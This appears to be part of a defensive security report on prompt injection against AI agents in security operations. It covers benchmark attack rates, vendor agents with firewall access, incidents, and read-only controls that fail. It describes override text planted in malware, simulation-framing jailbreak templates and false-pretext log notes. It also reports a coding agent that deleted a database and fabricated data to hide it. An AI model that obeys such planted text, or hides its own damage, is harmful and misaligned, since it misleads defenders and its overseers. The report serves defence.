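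That later test reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A SOC therefore gains little by keeping its choice of model secret, since an attack that works on the strongest model will often work on whichever model the SOC uses.

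### Models released since July 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now test new models against attacks collected in earlier rounds and publish the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's safety tests. They usually report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

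*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), reproduces most of Anthropic's July comparison. The news site The Decoder gives the remaining Claude figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a second comparison, from September.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's comparison | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's comparison |
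|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

GPT-5.6 Sol got different results in the two comparisons, so Astra's 8.5% in one can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0% in the other. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the rounds held in early 2026 and in April, and tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Both companies used attacks that people had developed against earlier models, so an attacker who tailored the text to Astra or Opus 5 would presumably succeed more often.

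OpenAI's internal test gives a much better figure. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train these models, so the test partly measures how well a model resists the attacker it was trained against. A model's rank on this test may not hold for other attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, of the three older GPT-5.6 models, Luna has the lowest attack success rate on OpenAI's test, at 2.94%, and Sol the highest, at 3.77%. On Gray Swan's attacks the order is reversed, and Luna fails more than twice as often as Sol.

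Models in the same family may not resist planted instructions equally well. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the result for another GPT-6 model. If OpenAI measured it in the same way as Astra's, planted instructions succeed about fourteen times as often against Sol as against Astra. A SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day has a strong reason to run a cheaper model than the flagship, and should look up that model's own figure.

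The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported two results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

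Some of the best published results depend on safeguards, meaning software around the model, such as a scanner for incoming text. Opus 5 had a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder points out that this holds only with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode, a feature of products such as Claude Cowork, scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. A company that connects Opus 5 to its own SIEM may not get the same protection, and a scanner there would have to look for hidden instructions in data that is already full of hostile text.

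The figures for Google's models are older. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack on an email agent succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The 2,679 proven attacks from the competition succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These numbers date quickly. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's test, and in November both Anthropic and OpenAI released successors.

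### A hundred attempts, or a thousand

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can be considerably more likely to succeed over many. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the text after each failure. These figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, not the test in the table above.

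If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, this gives 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The formula predicts more successes than testers have found:

| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
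| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Real attempts are not independent, because some combinations of task, tools and prompt are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one agent in ten obeys a planted instruction 1% of the time and the other nine never do. The average success rate for a single attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker succeeds against 6.3% of them, close to the measured figure for Opus 4.7. After 1,000 attempts the figure is still only 10%, far below the 63% from the formula. But for the company that owns the weak agent, the chance of a successful attack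 is 63% after 100 attempts and nearly 100% after 1,000. A company can't tell from the published average which kind of agent it has.

Attempts are also not independent because some texts work much more reliably than others, and this time the effect favours the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% is therefore an average over thousands of texts that failed and a few that work about half the time. An attacker who has found one of those few on his own copy of the model does not need a thousand attempts on the victim. Competitors also kept finding texts that worked, and successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

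Attackers can repeat injection attempts unusually easily against a SOC. Most companies can block a stranger who keeps emailing their assistant, but a login page or web server has to accept requests before anyone knows they are hostile, and the SOC wants a record of each one. At the rate in the first example, twenty failed logins a minute, an attacker can submit a thousand texts in 50 minutes.

A thousand failed logins may not count as a thousand attempts in the formula, because the SIEM may group them into one alert that the agent reads in a single investigation. Repetition within an investigation may not help either, since in *The blind sentinel* repeating a planted entry made it less effective. The attacker has to cause separate investigations, such as by spreading the logins over several addresses and days. He also usually can't see the verdicts, so he can't adapt as the attackers in these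 tests did unless he practises elsewhere first.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Low attack success rates may be misleading, because earlier defences looked strong until someone attacked them properly. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues beat twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite that work as evidence that such attacks easily get past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

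Developers responded by making adaptive attacks part of training. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, rewarding it for finding prompt injections that worked, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says this training made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red. But attacks from Gray Swan's competitors still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in at least a fifth of scenarios within 15 attempts. Astra narrowed that gap but did not close it. Testing has also become more realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agents in the software that companies deploy.

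David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre would see the fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 as real progress, but he would not expect further training to bring the rate to zero. Training does not give a model the separation of commands from data that protects a database against SQL injection.

Anthropic writes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", and OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, although these companies have the most to gain from claiming otherwise. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Someone may yet find an architecture that separates instructions from data. Until then, a security team can use the published rates to choose between models, but they are a poor basis for deciding that an agent can safely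 hold a firewall credential.

### What general tests leave out for a SOC

In the competition, the planted text always had to get the agent to take a harmful action that the user clearly did not want. A SOC agent can also cause harm without being told to, as when it isolated the payroll computer because of a false address. A benchmark that measures obedience has no obvious way to score that failure. Canale's cover stories caused the same kind of failure when they misled Gemini 4 without containing any instructions.

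General tests also reward a model for stopping when it notices an injection. Stopping protects an email assistant's user, but a triage agent that stops leaves an alert unassessed, which Seymour calls denial of analysis. The SOC needs the agent to recognise the planted text, report it as evidence of an attack and finish the investigation. An attack success rate that counts only harmful actions gives an agent that does this the same score as one that stops.

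Test scenarios also differ from security operations in how often the agent meets hostile text. In most scenarios, an instruction inside an email or a code comment is out of place, which gives the model a clue. A SOC agent reads exploit code, fake error messages and attackers' commands in nearly every case. This constant exposure might make a model more suspicious, or it might make a planted instruction look normal. The competition can't show which, because its scenarios covered areas such as shopping, healthcare, finance and software development. Each scenario also had only one planted passage, so the competition didn't test Karanjai and colleagues' context stitching, which spreads the text over several log entries.

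How the text reaches the model also matters. Anthropic describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included a request, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that Claude's defences are based on what the user wants, and here the request came from the user. An analyst who pastes a suspicious email into the chat, or an integration that puts alert text in the user's message, may likewise cause the model to treat an outsider's instructions as the user's. The low rates in the system cards apply to text that arrives through a tool.

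Finally, the model that answers may not be the one the SOC tested. Claude Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests, such as generating exploits, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. In Anthropic's July comparison, Opus 4.8 obeyed planted instructions about twice as often as Fable 5. Ordinary log analysis should not trigger the classifiers, but a log full of working exploit code might, and an attacker can put that code there. A SOC can record which model answered at each step and run its own injection tests on the substitute.

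## Commercial security agents and attacks seen in practice

Published resistance rates describe the model, but what planted text can do once a model obeys it depends on the product around the model. Several companies now sell security agents that can isolate computers, act against user accounts or change firewall policy. Attackers have also begun writing text for AI analysts to read. The figure of more than 90 organisations, often quoted as evidence of attacks on AI security tools, does not count such attacks.

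### What five companies' agents can change

Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls and security software, launched Cortex AgentiX in October 2025 to succeed its SOAR product. *The Agentic AI Platform for the Agentic Workforce of the Future* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) describes its ready-made agents. One investigates suspicious emails and contains the threat. Another collects forensic evidence from computers and can isolate them, and a third controls policy on firewalls, including those made by other companies.

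Cisco's firewall agents draft rules, investigate faulty VPN connections and look for overly permissive access. Cisco's undated product page, *AgenticOps for security management*, says the agents "prepare actions for your approval". Cisco also owns Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM. MSSP Alert's *Cisco’s Agentic AI Security Push* reports that Cisco announced six Splunk agents in 2026 for jobs such as triage, analysing malware and guiding a response.

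The other two companies, Blackpoint Cyber and Ivanti, are smaller. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that automatically contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Ivanti sells IT management software, including an agent that resolves employees' support requests. VentureBeat's *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations* (April 2026) describes that agent in a warning about other agents.

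| Agents | What they read | What they can change | Approval, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentiX email agent | Suspicious emails | Contains email threats | For actions the customer flags |
| AgentiX endpoint agent | Forensic evidence from computers | Isolates computers | For actions the customer flags |
| AgentiX network agent | Threats and firewall policy | Firewall policy | For actions the customer flags |
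| Cisco firewall agents | Administrators' requests, rules, traffic | Firewall rules, after review | An administrator approves prepared actions |
| Splunk SOC agents | Alerts, malware | "Security workflows", not specified | Not described |
| Blackpoint SOC agent | Threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts | Contains account threats | None when confidence is high |
| Ivanti self-service agent | Employees' support requests | Resolves common requests | Built-in approval rules |

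These descriptions come from announcements, a product page and news reports, so they show what the companies promise, not how a new installation behaves. Some of the promises are only marketing. For example, Palo Alto Networks advertises response times up to 98% shorter but does not explain how it calculated the figure.

Its description of approvals is more informative. A customer can flag any sensitive action so that a person has to confirm it first. This implies that unflagged actions run without confirmation, and the company doesn't name any action that is flagged by default. A buyer would have to check which actions are flagged at installation and find out who can remove a flag later.

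AgentiX agents have the same role-based permissions as human analysts, so an agent can't exceed an analyst's authority. This doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because analysts who respond to attacks need permission to isolate computers, and an attacker could trick an agent with that permission into misusing it. The email and endpoint agents both read material that attackers write and can act on what they read, as Nakajima's forensic agent could.

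Permissions also protect only the customers who set them. VentureBeat cites a 2026 survey by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders of 235 chief information security officers. It found that 86% of organisations did not enforce access policies for AI identities, and that only 5% of the officers felt confident they could contain a compromised agent. Saviynt sells software for managing AI identities, so it benefits from alarming results.

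VentureBeat credits Cisco with "autonomous firewall remediation", but Cisco's own page describes software that drafts changes for an administrator to review. Before the review, the software tests a change against real traffic, which should catch a rule that would cut off legitimate users. A rule that lets an attacker in wouldn't cut anyone off, so it could pass this test. Catching it would then depend on Cisco's separate check for excessive access.

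Two of these features could make a mistake last. Cisco's agents store the reason for every firewall rule so that later administrators can rely on it. If the reason came from planted text, the attacker's explanation would become part of the company's records. One of the Splunk agents builds automated playbooks. If planted text misled that agent, the playbook could do harm months later, when ordinary software that never processed the text runs it.

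An outsider's words have little influence on the confidence behind Blackpoint's agent's decisions if software calculates it from sign-in records, such as one account appearing in two distant countries within an hour. But if the confidence is a model's own estimate, as in Canale's tests, a plausible story could change it. A wrong decision would probably lock out a real employee. Attackers can already do that without AI on systems that lock an account after several wrong passwords, but an agent might let them do it to accounts and systems that have no such rule.

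### The argument from speed

Vendors let agents act alone because intruders move quickly. CrowdStrike, an EDR vendor, tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first system they access to another. According to its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the average breakout time for criminal intrusions fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

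When a person reviewed every alert, Canale's simulated company took about as long as that 2025 average to contain an attack. The two figures come from very different settings, but they suggest that a SOC with full human review would often act at about the time an average intruder reached a second machine. Even Canale's automatic containment would have been too slow for the fastest intruder.

Defenders can also counter a fast intruder without giving an agent write access. For example, they can block outbound connections, which works at once and involves no model that the intruder could mislead. In a case from CrowdStrike's report, criminals talked an employee of a US law firm into giving them remote access to a workstation. Less than three minutes later, they tried to send data out with a file-transfer program, but the firewall blocked the connection. They switched to Google Drive, and CrowdStrike's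 threat-hunting team detected them before they had finished.

CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025. Intruders increasingly log in with real credentials and use the company's own administrative tools. To stop them, a response agent often has to act against an employee's account or a legitimate program, which makes the decision harder and mistakes more harmful.

### Where the figure of 90 organisations came from

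VentureBeat's headline of 21 April 2026 said that attackers had hijacked AI security tools at more than 90 organisations and that the next wave had write access to the firewall. OODA Loop's brief of the same title repeated the headline and the opening claims. The number goes back to CrowdStrike, and its meaning changed along the way:

1. CrowdStrike's threat report describes an attack in August 2025. Someone uploaded malicious packages of Nx, a tool for building software, to npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The packages contained a program that used the victim's own AI command-line tools, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code.
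2. In a press release about the report, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that attackers had exploited legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations by injecting malicious prompts.
3. VentureBeat's headline called these "AI security tools", although the article under it refers to "legitimate AI tools".

CrowdStrike doesn't explicitly connect the two statements, but they almost certainly refer to the same customers, because the number, the method and the stolen goods all match. If so, the figure of 90 counts organisations that ran malicious code. Some of their systems may have had no AI tool installed, or one that refused, so the number of tools that helped the attacker could be lower.

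VentureBeat changed a second figure. It reported that state-sponsored use of AI in attacks rose by 89%, but CrowdStrike's 89% covers attacks by all groups that use AI, including ordinary criminals.

The Nx attack also wasn't indirect prompt injection. The attacker's program was already running on the developer's computer and gave the AI tool its task directly, so the tool had no reason to distinguish the program from its user. The pasted prompt in Anthropic's staff exercise worked for a similar reason.

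In its warning, VentureBeat contrasts the hijacked tools, which it says could only read and summarise, with new agents that can make changes. But command-line coding assistants can usually edit files and run commands, which is why the attackers wanted them. The hijacked tools already had write access to a developer's computer, though no one has reported that they were connected to a firewall.

The Nx attack suggests that malware on a SOC analyst's laptop could give instructions to the security agent running there. If the agent is logged in to the firewall, the malware could use that connection too. Marking log fields as untrusted wouldn't help, because the instructions would come from the malware rather than from text planted in a log. The SOC would need the firewall, or some other system outside the laptop, to limit or confirm firewall changes.

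VentureBeat's article is also partly about a product from Ivanti, which it describes as having built in policy enforcement, approval gates and data context validation from the start. It quotes a customer who plans to use the software and ends with a call for every vendor to provide the same three features. These features may well be useful, but the article includes no test of them.

### OWASP's ten categories

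VentureBeat takes its account of the danger from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. In December 2025, OWASP released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 security researchers. The table gives VentureBeat's summary of each category and the closest example from the experiments and incidents.

CrowdStrike's threat report describes one of those incidents. In the third quarter of 2025, an attacker published an MCP server called postmark-mcp, which imitated a real one that lets agents send email through the Postmark service. The copy also forwarded users' emails to the attacker.

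| OWASP category | What goes wrong | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | The agent treats outside text as instructions | The order to hide a scheduled task in Nakajima's tests |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool to do harm | The DNS change in Ghostjacking |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials broader than its task | An agent that inherits an analyst's Cloudflare key |
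| Supply chain | The agent loads a malicious tool | postmark-mcp |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs an attacker's code | The commands in Tenet's fake error reports |
| Memory poisoning | False information persists between sessions | A false reason stored with a firewall rule (hypothetical) |
| Inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | A forged message to an agent with more privileges |
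| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others | Seer passing the attacker's fix to Cursor |
| Human-agent trust | A person accepts a persuasive but false account | False diagnoses with true local details |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose while seeming to comply | None that involves planted text |

VentureBeat considers the first three most relevant to SOC agents with write access, and all three apply to Ghostjacking. Human-agent trust belongs with them whenever a person approves the agent's proposals.

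The case of the payroll computer in the failed-login example is harder to classify because the agent's goal never changed, but it acted on a false fact. A team that works through the list looking only for hijacked goals could miss it.

Some of the recommended remedies also fit SOCs poorly. To counter goal hijacking, VentureBeat advises companies to block content from untrusted sources if it contains instructions, but a SOC that did this would throw away evidence. VentureBeat also advises authenticating messages between agents. This would stop a forged message but not the attack through Seer, because the analysis of the fake error came from Seer itself.

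VentureBeat pairs each of the ten categories with a "proof case", but none of the cases is about a SOC agent. Two are general statistics about machine and AI identities. One is a simulation in which a single compromised agent affected 87% of later decisions within four hours. In another, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer database and then invented data to hide the loss, but VentureBeat mentions no attacker. These cases make the categories believable for agents in general but don't show how often they occur in security operations.

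The article's list of audit questions is more practical. The first question is which agents have write access to live firewalls, identity systems or endpoint controls, and a later one is which agents can take irreversible actions without human approval. Most companies could answer the first by checking what their agents' credentials allow, without having to predict how the model will behave.

### Text written for AI analysts

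CrowdStrike's threat report describes an attack on an AI that was sorting incoming email, a case much closer to this report's subject than the Nx attack, though it received less attention. The attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI and make the email more likely to escape detection. CrowdStrike calls this experimentation and says such methods have not yet worked consistently at scale. It gives no details of the text and does not say whether this email got through.

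An earlier example is a malware sample that Check Point Research described in June 2025. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files. The sample contained text telling any AI model that analysed it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions. The malware looked unfinished, and Check Point called it a prototype.

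The malware author used a direct override, one of the weakest methods. In Choi and colleagues' tests on malware files, direct overrides failed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but false descriptions of a file's purpose usually worked. An attacker could switch between these methods by rewriting a few sentences, so the failure in 2025 is weak evidence of how the next sample will perform.

Both attacks aimed to make an AI overlook something, which is the most natural goal for someone who has sent a phishing email or written malware. The agent doesn't need write access for this to work, so an agent that only reads and labels is as vulnerable as one that can isolate computers. A successful attempt is unlikely to become public, because the victim sees a message or file that the AI has marked as harmless.

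### The internal AI tool in the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean state-sponsored group. The attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools during the theft, which makes this the largest incident so far in which a victim's AI is known to have played a part.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises Binance's first report. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems was trying to install an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they posed as recruiters to another employee and gave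 him a coding assignment that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used this second employee's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' computers. On one of these computers, they found permission to deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script that launched the attack on the wallets.

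It is unclear how the attackers misused the AI tool. A statement from Binance, quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the hackers exploited a flaw in the tool but does not describe it. The accounts also disagree about what the attackers took over. The National and ITPro report that it was the engineers' wallets, but The Block refers to their devices, which fits better with the attackers finding a deployment permission on one.

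At least three explanations are possible. The attackers may have used the tool as the second employee could have, because they controlled his computer and perhaps his login. They may have exploited an ordinary software flaw. Or they may have planted text where the tool would read it while working for one of the other engineers. No account mentions planted text, and the first explanation requires the fewest assumptions, so the theft should not count as indirect prompt injection unless Binance publishes evidence of it.

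Whichever explanation is right, the tool gave someone at one employee's computer a way into two others. It must have been able to run something on those computers, change something they relied on, or retrieve credentials for them. Limiting what one employee could reach through the tool would have helped under all three explanations, while separating instructions from data would have helped only under the third. The National reports that Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

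Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this tool was the only new element. The other steps relied on a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which needed an AI model. He called the hack the first large incident in which the public record even raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools.

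### No confirmed change to a firewall or endpoint

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of planted text making a SOC agent change a firewall rule or isolate a computer. VentureBeat acknowledged in April 2026 that agents that rewrite infrastructure had not yet been exploited "in production at scale", which does not rule out isolated cases. PointGuard AI noted that Ghostjacking was a laboratory demonstration.

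One likely reason is that few companies have fully deployed such agents. According to Cisco figures cited by MSSP Alert, 85% of enterprises are experimenting with AI agents of some kind and 5% have deployed them at scale. Companies that give agents write access to a firewall must be a small part of that 5%. Attackers also have easier methods. The group that robbed Binance mostly used fake job interviews and stolen credentials, and did not need to guess which text would manipulate a model.

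Such an attack may also have happened without anyone recognising it. VentureBeat points out that a SIEM would record an authorised identity performing an authorised action, which raises no alarm. A company that later found a harmful firewall rule might blame an analyst's mistake or a faulty playbook. To connect the rule with planted text, investigators would need a record of everything the agent had read before it made the change, not just a log of the agent's name and the new rule.

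## Read-only permissions and how they fail

An agent that can only read can't change a firewall rule, even if it follows instructions in planted text. But companies use "read-only" for limits of very different strength. The limit may be a sentence in the agent's prompt, a short list of tools, a setting in the connector (the program that passes the agent's requests to another system), a restriction on the credential the connector uses, or a restriction in the other system itself. Once planted text has led the model to attempt a change, the prompt no longer helps, and each of the other limits can fail in its own way.

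### One firewall rule

Suppose an attacker sends a web request containing a note claiming that his IP address belongs to the company's vulnerability scanner. A triage agent reads the note in the log, accepts it, and tries to add a firewall rule that allows traffic from that address.

| Where the company set the limit | What happens to the new rule | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: an instruction to change nothing | The firewall adds it | The model has already disregarded the prompt |
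| Tool list: no tool for adding rules | The agent has no direct way to request it | Another tool, such as a command line, can do the same job |
| Connector: read-only mode | The connector rejects the request | The connector's check has a flaw |
| Credential: an account that can only read | The firewall rejects the request | The agent holds or finds a stronger credential |
| Firewall: accepts changes only from a separate management system | The firewall rejects the request, even from an administrator's account | The agent can also reach the management system |

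The firewall enforces the last two limits by checking only which account or system sent the request. It never interprets the attacker's note.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, base their guidance for companies that use agents on the same idea. "The model is never the control," they write, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They put most weight on default-deny for tool calls, in which a program outside the model checks every call and rejects any that the company has not expressly allowed. They also want companies to filter data before it reaches the model, so that an agent can't retrieve records that the analyst it works for couldn't open.

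Elsewhere, AWS describes such controls as a box around the agent that is "deterministic in its enforcement", but suggests that specialised AI agents might replace some of the fixed rules over time. That would give an attacker another model to manipulate, unless the new agents read nothing written by outsiders.

### Gravwell's one hard limit

Gravwell sells a platform for storing and searching security logs. In September 2026 it released five agents that investigate cases, triage alerts, answer administrators' questions, write daily summaries and audit the platform. In the company's announcement, *Gravwell 5.10 Brings Environment-Aware AI Agents to Security Operations*, Browning calls the case agent "read-only by default" and says it saves a query only when someone explicitly instructs it to.

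Smith (2026), in *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit*, asked David Fritz, Gravwell's vice-president of research, whether this restriction is technically enforced or just an instruction the model follows. Fritz indicated that it is mostly an instruction. An agent with write access can create or modify items in Gravwell, and deleting them is the only action blocked under every configuration. Gravwell's other limits are instructions to the model, and Fritz acknowledged that a model "can choose to ignore that".

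Each agent workflow is a graph of steps, and each step has its own prompt and list of tools. When the triage agent gathers evidence, it can run certain queries but can't create anything or reach the public internet. It then passes its findings to a step that writes a playbook for the analyst.

| Limit | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No deletion | The platform, in every configuration |
| Order of the steps | The workflow software |
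| Tools available in each step | A list in the agent's specification; neither account explains how the platform treats a call outside it |
| Save a query only when told to | The prompt, once the agent has write access |

Even with the ban on deletion, an agent that can modify alert rules can edit one so that it never matches anything, which hides an attack as well as deleting the rule would. The edit might even be harder to notice than a missing rule. Gravwell's audit agent looks for alerts that never fire, so it could catch such a change, but a rule for a rare attack may not fire for months even if it is intact.

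The exception for explicit instructions is also weak. Given what Ye and colleagues found, a log entry written in an analyst's style might count as an explicit instruction.

Neither account describes a firewall tool, so the direct harm would be to Gravwell's own queries and alerts. But Fritz mentioned that Gravwell can call other companies' MCP servers. If a customer connected one that controls a firewall, a ban on deleting Gravwell's own items would presumably not apply to that server.

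Removing write access would still leave a risk that does not arise when a person starts the agent. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) describes the lowest of AWS's four agent scopes as read-only work that a person starts and that follows a fixed path. Gravwell's triage agent is started by an alert, and anyone who can attempt a login can cause an alert by failing, so an outsider can influence when the agent runs and what it reads. Gravwell's planned version 6.0 will also let customers run agents in an open-ended loop, without the fixed graph.

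Gravwell logs the agents' tool calls separately from the model's own account of its work, so an analyst can use the logs to reconstruct a session after an attack.

### Labels and descriptions

Some tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may carry a "read-only" label. The tool's developer supplies this label and nothing checks it, so a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. In a March 2026 post, the protocol's maintainers call these labels hints and write that "they aren't enforcement" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard therefore requires an agent program to distrust labels unless it trusts the server, and to assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes.

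A tool falsely labeled read-only can also bypass human confirmation, because some programs ask a person to confirm only calls that might change something. Most tools have no such label. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 325 of 1,856 tools used the field that holds it. The read-only mode of GitHub's connector is a stronger option, but only about 17% of users turn it on, according to the maintainers.

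The model chooses tools by their written descriptions, which may be wrong as well. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program built on a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. The program found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools and on 35% of the servers. In a test on 400 tools that people had checked, 96% of the mismatches it reported were real.

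Most mismatches between a tool's description and its code don't involve write access. The most common kind was a description that overstated what the tool could do. About a quarter were mainly undeclared side effects, which can include changing stored data, sending data elsewhere and using excessive resources. But one tool was described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, when its code ran any command it received and saved the changes. A security team that approved this tool from its description would have unknowingly given its agent write access.

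### A credential with more rights than the tools need

Even an accurate tool list does not show what the agent's credentials allow. A triage agent may have only a log-search tool, while its connector authenticates with an administrator's token because that was easiest to set up. Keeping the agent read-only then depends on the search tool working exactly as its developer intended.

SANS's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations already ran agents that need their own credentials. It warns that agents in cloud environments often have the same standing privileges as the people they assist. Palo Alto Networks limits each agent to the actions assigned to it and to the permissions of the person using it. Text planted in a phishing email can therefore do more when an administrator asks the agent about the email than when a junior analyst does.

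AWS's *Agentic security* recommends giving each agent its own identity, with temporary credentials that cover only its task. A triage agent would get an account created for reading logs, like the restricted roles that limited Nakajima's forensic agent. The company also has to account for every credential the agent can reach. In Ghostjacking, the connection for reading firewall logs was read-only, but the agent had another connection that could change DNS.

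### Read-only modes that let changes through

Connectors often offer a read-only mode for tools that accept free-form queries. The connector inspects each query and blocks any it identifies as making changes. Such queries are hard to identify because the same command can be written in many ways, and a query can also call stored procedures that make changes. The database can enforce the restriction more simply, by checking whether the account has permission to write.

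Between November 2025 and September 2026, maintainers disclosed flaws of this kind in several connectors. Chen (2025), in *CVE-2025-58337*, announced one in the connector for the Apache Doris database. Vulners' *GHSA-X3CV-R3G3-FPG9 Neo4j Labs MCP Servers* lists another for the Neo4j database. GitHub's *GHSA-CR22-WJX7-2W6M* (2026) covers a flaw in a connector for Kubernetes, which runs applications on groups of servers, and AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) covers one in a connector for MySQL.

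| Connector | What went wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | A user with a read-only account could make changes | 0.6.0 |
| Neo4j | The check missed changes made by procedures that a query called | 0.6.0 |
| Kubernetes | The connector hid forbidden tools from the list but still ran them on request | 3.6.0 |
| MySQL | The check misjudged some statements and let them run | 1.0.23 |

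These are ordinary software errors that a person could exploit without any AI. An agent makes them easier to reach, because an outsider who can't log in to the connector may be able to plant text for an agent that has access.

The Kubernetes flaw is the simplest. The connector's settings removed write tools from the list shown to the model, but the code that ran the tools never checked those settings, so anyone who knew a tool's name could still call it. GitHub's advisory describes the control as "effectively cosmetic". A security team that tested the connector only by looking at the list would have found nothing wrong, so a proper test has to request a forbidden change and confirm that it fails.

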